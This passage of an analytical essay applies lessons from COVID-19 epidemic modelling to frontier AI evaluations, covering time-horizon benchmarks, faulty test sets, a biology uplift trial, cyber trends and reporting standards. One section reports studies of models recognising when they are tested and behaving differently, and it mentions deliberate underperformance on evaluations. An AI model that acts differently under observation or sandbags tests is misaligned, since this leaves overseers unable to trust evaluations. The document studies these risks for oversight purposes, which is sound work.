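METR still had to judge whether Sol reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, and concluded that it did not. It cited other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This was sensible, though the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, and the scores came from the company whose model METR was judging. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to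 treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The time horizon therefore did little to settle the one threshold question METR is known to have applied it to in this case. Its influence on opinion is clearer. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors studying the time-horizon chart obsessively, and companies competing for higher scores. It also says companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, hoping to keep the line rising. They had plenty of other reasons to spend that money, so it would be rash to attribute the spending to the chart.

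### Longer tasks and real work

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

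The rapid growth continued on tasks with checkable answers. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

Results from real work are very different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. By these estimates, a 50% success rate would correspond to a task of a few hours at most, less than a tenth of a working week.

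Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates the real-world horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks because a computer can score them, and that the gap is growing.

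Part of the gap comes from differences in how task time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert already familiar with the work might be up to ten times as fast. Even with a full tenfold adjustment, OpenAI's horizon would be less than a third of the benchmark estimate. OpenAI's figures are also internal estimates, and the company chose which ones to publish. Still, they are a better guide than METR's chart to how much research OpenAI can already hand over to AI. They are less useful for comparing companies, because each company works on different tasks.

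### Faults in the tests

METR's difficulties came mainly from interpreting its results. In other evaluations, the questions or the marking were wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real open-source projects. The AI receives a description of a fault or a missing feature and has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the new code works. OpenAI published it in 2024, after professional developers screened the problems to remove unfair ones. AI companies adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI also included it among its tests for self-improvement, for example in the safety report on GPT-5.

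In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in the benchmark that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI looked where faults were most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the other 362 problems may also contain faults.

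OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. That exposure raises scores, while the faulty tests lower them. The two effects don't cancel out predictably, because a model that has memorized the original solution can pass even a test that rejects other correct ones. Two models with the same score might therefore differ a good deal in ability.

The known consequence is that OpenAI stopped relying on the benchmark. It recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but had to audit that one too later in 2026. No release decision is known to have depended on the faulty scores, and OpenAI used several other tests for self-improvement. Still, a test that rejects correct work is especially concerning near a capability threshold, because it can make a dangerous model look safe.

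FrontierMath had faults on a larger scale. Epoch AI, a research institute, created this benchmark from difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch kept most of them private so that models could not learn the answers. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it gets no credit. People are unlikely to notice the error while almost every model fails anyway, so errors can last longest in the hardest tests. Few outsiders could check the problems, because they were kept private. By contrast, CovidSim's code was published, which let users at Edinburgh find a bug that its developers had missed.

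FrontierMath scores shaped opinion about how close AI was to research mathematics, but the benchmark is not tied to any safety threshold, and no governance decision is known to have relied on it. Epoch deserves credit for looking for the errors and publishing the result. Other benchmarks may have as many errors that nobody has looked for.

### Biology: the safeguards came before the trial

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for High capability in biology. It chose to treat the system as High anyway and switched on the corresponding safeguards. The evaluations clearly affected OpenAI's decision, which was to release the system with more protection rather than to wait.

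There was reason to worry, because by then leading language models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of how to plan and troubleshoot experiments. But laboratory work also depends on manual skills that are hard to put into words, so someone who knows what to do may still be unable to do it.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigning 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with or without help from language models. They registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results. They describe the study as the largest public trial of its kind. Of the participants with AI help, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without.

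Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, chance could easily hide a real effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the group without AI to 6 points in favour of the group with it. At the upper end, AI help would nearly double the success rate, from 6.6% to about 12.7%. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

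The trial also can't settle whether OpenAI was right, because its results came out seven months after the release and the decision should be judged by how likely the danger seemed at the time. Suppose missing a real danger would do 99 times as much harm as imposing needless safeguards. By the same rule as for lockdowns, OpenAI should then act if it thinks the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The trial's result of four successes against five cannot show that the chance was below 1%.

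The risk also depends on people other than the average novice. An attack would need one capable and determined person, and a trial with 153 participants is unlikely to include anyone like that. The trial's results don't apply to later models, which are considerably stronger.

OpenAI's critics could fairly object that this reasoning would justify almost any precaution, since no affordable trial can rule out a 1% chance. That objection is stronger against burdensome measures. Safeguards on biology questions mainly inconvenience some legitimate researchers, and a company can relax them if better evidence emerges. No developer is known to have relaxed its safeguards because of this trial.

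### Cyber: a trend that new models overtook

AISI measures hacking ability in much the same way as METR measures software skills. It gives AI models cybersecurity tasks and expresses their difficulty as the time a human expert would need. It first estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later revised this estimate to 4.7 months, and by May 2026 newer models had exceeded the faster trend.

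The revision makes a large difference to anyone planning ahead. Each figure comes from the same formula as for an epidemic, 2^(months ÷ doubling time):

| Time ahead | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times |

An official who expected an eightfold rise to take two years would have seen it in 14 months. In March 2020, SAGE was similarly surprised by how fast the epidemic was growing.

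The reason AISI's estimate changed is less clear. Progress may have accelerated, or the first estimate may have rested on too few models to be reliable. New models also arrive only a few at a time, so two results above the trend line might mean that the doubling time has fallen again, or that progress has jumped once and will return to its earlier pace. Only later releases can show which is right, and a government that waits for them has less time to prepare.

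AISI exists to inform the British government, so ministers have presumably seen the figures, but no decision is publicly known to have depended on them. The doubling time would matter most for deciding how long a safety assessment stays valid. If a model's abilities are a quarter of the level that would cause concern, its successors would reach that level in 16 months at the slower rate and in just over nine months at the faster rate.

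## Which lessons carry over to AI evaluations

Few people have compared epidemic modelling with AI evaluation. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a post from 2020, looks at how institutions responded to the pandemic and to the risks of AI. It notes that countries failed to apply what they had learned from SARS to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* finds the differences between biological and AI risks more compelling than the similarities. The closest comparison is in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation. It likens forecasts of human-level AI to pandemic preparedness modelling, and discloses that language models drafted most of its text. Applying the record of epidemic models to AI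 evaluations is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how similar the two are.

### Where the comparison fails

Epidemic models are built on a known mechanism: infected people infect the people they meet. AI evaluators have no comparable mechanism to model. *Declare and Justify* (2024) explains that training produces abilities nobody designed, so developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then". A trend line of AI capabilities is therefore more like the curve IHME fitted to deaths than like a model of transmission, because it extends a past pattern without representing what causes it.

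People who forecast COVID-19 deaths found out within weeks whether they were right. Evaluators of catastrophic AI risks usually have no actual harm to compare their results with. They can check whether a high score predicts success at real work, but not how often a model with that score leads to an attack. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* argues that capability results have to be converted into risk assessments before they can inform important decisions.

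Smaller failures could supply some of the missing evidence. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The agencies define a "near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk that an AI agent would break its operator's controls, although the agent did not do so. If companies counted near-misses in the same way, evaluators could check whether the models that did worst in tests also had the most near-misses.

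AI systems also change faster than the virus did. When new variants made the US scenario hub's projections out of date, modellers could keep their equations and change the numbers in them, but a new AI model may fail in ways its predecessor never did. By the time Hong and colleagues reported their laboratory trial of novices, companies had already replaced the models it tested. *Declare and Justify* warns that evaluators may have only a few generations of models to build a track record.

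Developers run many of the tests that could delay their own products. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recalls how Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. The cars' software recognised the test and cut emissions while it lasted. An AI model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, without anyone at the developer intending this.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses to 12 AI models and asked them which were which. The study measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

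A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap of more than 1% between when they thought they were being observed and when they did not. It also cites a finding that models' stated suspicions of a test have little effect on what they do. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

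Test awareness can make a model behave worse as well as better. A model may misbehave in a simulation because it has inferred that nobody will get hurt, so evaluators can't correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use.

AI evaluators have an advantage over epidemic modellers because a company can postpone a release as a precaution, whereas the coronavirus spread while scientists deliberated. AI hacking ability also grows more slowly than infections did. Infections could increase 32-fold in 20 days, while hacking ability that doubles every 4.7 months increases by about 10% in that time. Much of the hurry in AI testing comes from what McCaslin and colleagues call aggressive commercial schedules. But once people are using a model, waiting exposes them to any danger it poses, just as waiting in March 2020 exposed people to the virus. If a company has published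 the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, the company often cannot take the model back.

### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is the nearest AI equivalent to EPIFORGE, the epidemic forecasters' checklist. They consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under STREAM, a company should describe the threat, the number and type of questions, the marking, the uncertainty and how human experts scored. It should also disclose notable disagreements about the results and how much time its staff had to interpret them before release. A company can satisfy STREAM with a poor test if it reports the test well, and EPIFORGE has the same limitation.

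*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to any one test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of how the company got the best performance from its model, or concrete conditions that would prove the report's conclusions wrong.

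These companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the scores are a baseline and not a measure of compliance. Reed and colleagues had helped write the standard, but they let the companies dispute the scores before the scores were published. They also chose unusually detailed reports, so the typical report was probably worse.

There is less evidence about later reports, and it is not encouraging. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on outside audits as inconsistent and says that, by some analyses, its quality has declined. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an automatic way to measure how complete AI companies' reporting is, but the method can include only results that have reached a shared database.

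Official guidance on AI evaluations has grown in 2026, mostly through the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary practices for choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. A companion document published in February, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of test scores. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a further draft from August, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations designing their own evaluations.

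In July, the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union issued joint advice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, and why, before they start. But it does not cover tests of AI agents, tests of how models tend to behave, studies of how much AI helps people, or how to interpret results. It therefore would not apply to METR's time horizons or Hong's trial.

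The same document notes a stricter rule in the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid, including in real-world conditions, which is a demanding standard for tests of harms that nobody has observed.

None of this guidance covers what an official facing a deadline should do with an uncertain result. The pandemic record supports six rules that might help.

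### Name the decision and the result that would change it

SAGE worked for weeks without knowing which outcomes ministers would refuse to accept. The question Ferguson asked on 13 March about hospital capacity was useful because an answer of "no" ruled out a policy.

Before testing, an AI company could write down which results would lead it to add safeguards or delay a release. STREAM already includes a criterion for results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. In its January draft, NIST asks evaluators to document how they intend to use their results, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

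The main objection to a published pass mark is that it gives a company a reason to score just below it. The company could do this without cheating, by putting less effort into finding the prompts and tools that bring out a model's abilities. The International Network wants evaluators to record each change to their procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which would make weak effort easier to spot. An outside body could also set the minimum effort.

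A clear threshold may still be hard to apply. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. METR tried to measure AI's contribution at Anthropic, but the resulting range was too wide to show whether the company had reached its own threshold. A different percentage would probably be no easier to measure.

### Label each result

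People can easily misread what an AI result claims, as they did with Report 9's scenarios. Four labels would prevent most such mistakes:

| Label | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | What the model did in this test | It solved 60 of 100 problems |
| Bound | The least or the most it can do | It broke into a simulated network, so it can do at least that |
| Scenario | What would follow if stated assumptions held | The damage if 1,000 criminals used it |
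| Forecast | What the evaluator expects to happen | The next model will reach the threshold by June |

Mistaking a lower bound for an upper bound causes the most trouble. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have had poor instructions, so tests give a lower bound on a model's abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that arguments for a model's safety often assume that it probably cannot cause harm with an ability it has not shown in tests. This assumption treats the lower bound as an upper bound, so it needs separate support, such as evidence that several teams tried hard to draw the ability out and that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

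Labels are easy to add, but they may not change how people read a number that is already famous, as Report 9's death toll was by the time the government called it illustrative. Calling a result a scenario can also make it impossible to prove wrong, so evaluators should give every forecast a date and record the result's assumptions precisely enough for someone to check them later.

### Report how the result moves under other assumptions

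Report 9's estimate of deaths in an unchecked epidemic was far less sensitive to R0 than its suppression results were. A minister needed to know which numbers would change substantially if the assumptions were wrong.

Reed and colleagues give an AI example. OpenAI tested o3 on questions about faults in virology experiments and asked it to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends asking for every correct answer, which is harder:

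| Format | o1 (older model) | o3 (newer model) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

The easier format showed no progress between the two models, while the harder one showed a good deal. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which may explain part of the difference. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide improvement.

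Uncertainty also depends on what a score is supposed to represent. NIST's AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on one fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind, as Executive Gov explains. Suppose that a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its score on those 200 questions is then exactly 70%. If they are a random sample of the subject, the 95% interval for the whole subject is

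70% ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 64% to 76%

A company that wants to know whether its model understands virology needs the second figure. NIST applied a more elaborate version of this calculation to 22 models and three benchmarks.

Evaluators cannot try every combination of prompts, tools and marking rules, because each run takes time and money. They also choose which alternatives count as reasonable, so a company could vary only those unlikely to change the result. It would help to start with the assumptions that critics doubt most and report whether changing any of them reverses the decision. This would be much more useful to an official than a table of 40 similar scores.

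### Have independent teams repeat it, with a deadline

Outside users found a bug in CovidSim that its developers had missed, but waiting for a second opinion delayed Britain's fatality estimate by almost three weeks. AI evaluators should therefore send their first results to decision-makers immediately, labelled as unconfirmed, while other teams check them.

Governments have begun to build the capacity to do this for AI. By May 2026, NIST's AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often gave the centre versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers look for abilities that the public version would refuse to use.

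But teams that run the same test repeat its faults. Many laboratories could have confirmed each other's scores on SWE-bench Verified without noticing its faulty marking. Some of the outside teams should therefore build their own tests, although this is slower and more expensive than rerunning someone else's.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that postponing action for lack of "enough" evidence could leave policymakers unable to act when they need to. It recommends starting with rules that make companies investigate and share information about risks. Such rules would address part of that concern, but the decision also needs a fixed date, so that waiting ends whether or not the second team has finished. Before a release, the date can be fairly far off, since a few weeks add little to a model's abilities and the public can't use it yet. If the model is already in use, the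 date should be close.

### Disclose the methods, with a route for dangerous material

In March 2020, outsiders could not challenge the code and minutes because they had not seen them. AI evaluators have a better reason for secrecy than SAGE had, since an attacker could learn from a detailed biology test, and published questions can end up in the next model's training data. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies leave the dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement in the report. They also want the report to include one example question, which would do little harm even if the test is private. Edwards reports that NIST's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. NIST has also launched a programme that tests models on data it keeps hidden, according to Executive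 Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

This route works only if the public can trust the independent body, and it must not become a way to hide embarrassing results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators who work inside a company should state whether redacted passages are material to their conclusions. The evidence missing from METR's assessment of Anthropic was central, so such a statement would have warned readers how little they could check.

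*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* concedes that developers may be less willing to volunteer if they have to disclose more. But it also cites METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided private information without demanding the right to approve the text. A law could require developers to take part. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation". It also cites an October Reuters report on a fight over what independent reviews should make public.

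### Set a review date and plan a validation study

The American scenario hub asked its teams for new projections because the old ones expired. An urgent decision about AI should also have an expiry date, based on how far the AI model was from the danger level and how fast models are improving. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and propose events that would trigger an earlier review.

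A review achieves little without new evidence, so somebody has to start collecting it when the decision is made. In biology, this means larger trials. Suppose that help from a newer model doubles novices' success rate, from the 6.6% that Hong and colleagues found without AI to 13.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers would need this many people in each group:

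n ≈ 7.85 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 320

That makes about 640 people, compared with 153 in the original trial. A study this large might well finish after the company has replaced the model. It would still be useful if researchers also gave the participants' tasks to the models directly, because they could then learn whether a quick automated test predicts how much a model helps people. If it does, they could use that test on the model's successors.

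Review dates can also do harm. Safeguards might lapse on schedule while the danger remains, or stay in place for years because nobody paid for the study needed to review them. The decision therefore has to include what happens if the evidence isn't ready by the review date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers publish which of the evaluators' recommendations they will adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports, so outsiders would at least notice a missed deadline.

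### A "cannot rule out" finding, rewritten

Suppose that a company tests a new model and reports: "We cannot rule out that this model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm." A reader can't tell whether the company found something alarming or never ran a suitable test, or what it means to do next. A decision note that followed the six rules might look like this, with invented results and dates:

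| | Decision note |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release the model on 1 March with filters and account checks for biology questions, or without them. |
| What would change it | We would leave the safeguards off if the model scored clearly below experts at laboratory troubleshooting. We would remove them later if a trial ruled out a doubling of novices' success. |
| Measurement | The model answered 52% of 200 troubleshooting questions correctly (95% interval 45–59%). Experts averaged 40% in the same format. |
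| Bound | This is the least it can do. Better prompts might raise the score, and the model may have recognised the test and held back. We have no upper bound on how much it would help a novice. |
| Other assumptions | The score is 49% without questions that may have leaked into training, and 46% with a standard prompt. Neither changes the decision. |
| Independent check | A government institute got 50% with its own software. A second team will finish on 20 March. We are not waiting for it, because we can easily remove the safeguards. |
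| Disclosure | Our methods and one harmless example question are public. The institute has the rest and confirms that nothing we withheld affects the conclusion. |
| Review | 1 July, or earlier if we give the model new tools. A trial with 640 novices starts in April. If it has not reported by the review, the safeguards stay and we will explain the delay. |

The note expresses no more certainty than the original sentence, but it is specific enough for critics to dispute. They might say that doubling is the wrong threshold, because a smaller increase could matter if it helped one determined attacker. They might also object that a score on written questions is a poor guide to laboratory skill, and the novice trial is a good reason to think so.

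In the note, not waiting for the second team makes sense only because the safeguards impose little burden. A company would need stronger evidence before withdrawing a model that hospitals already relied on.
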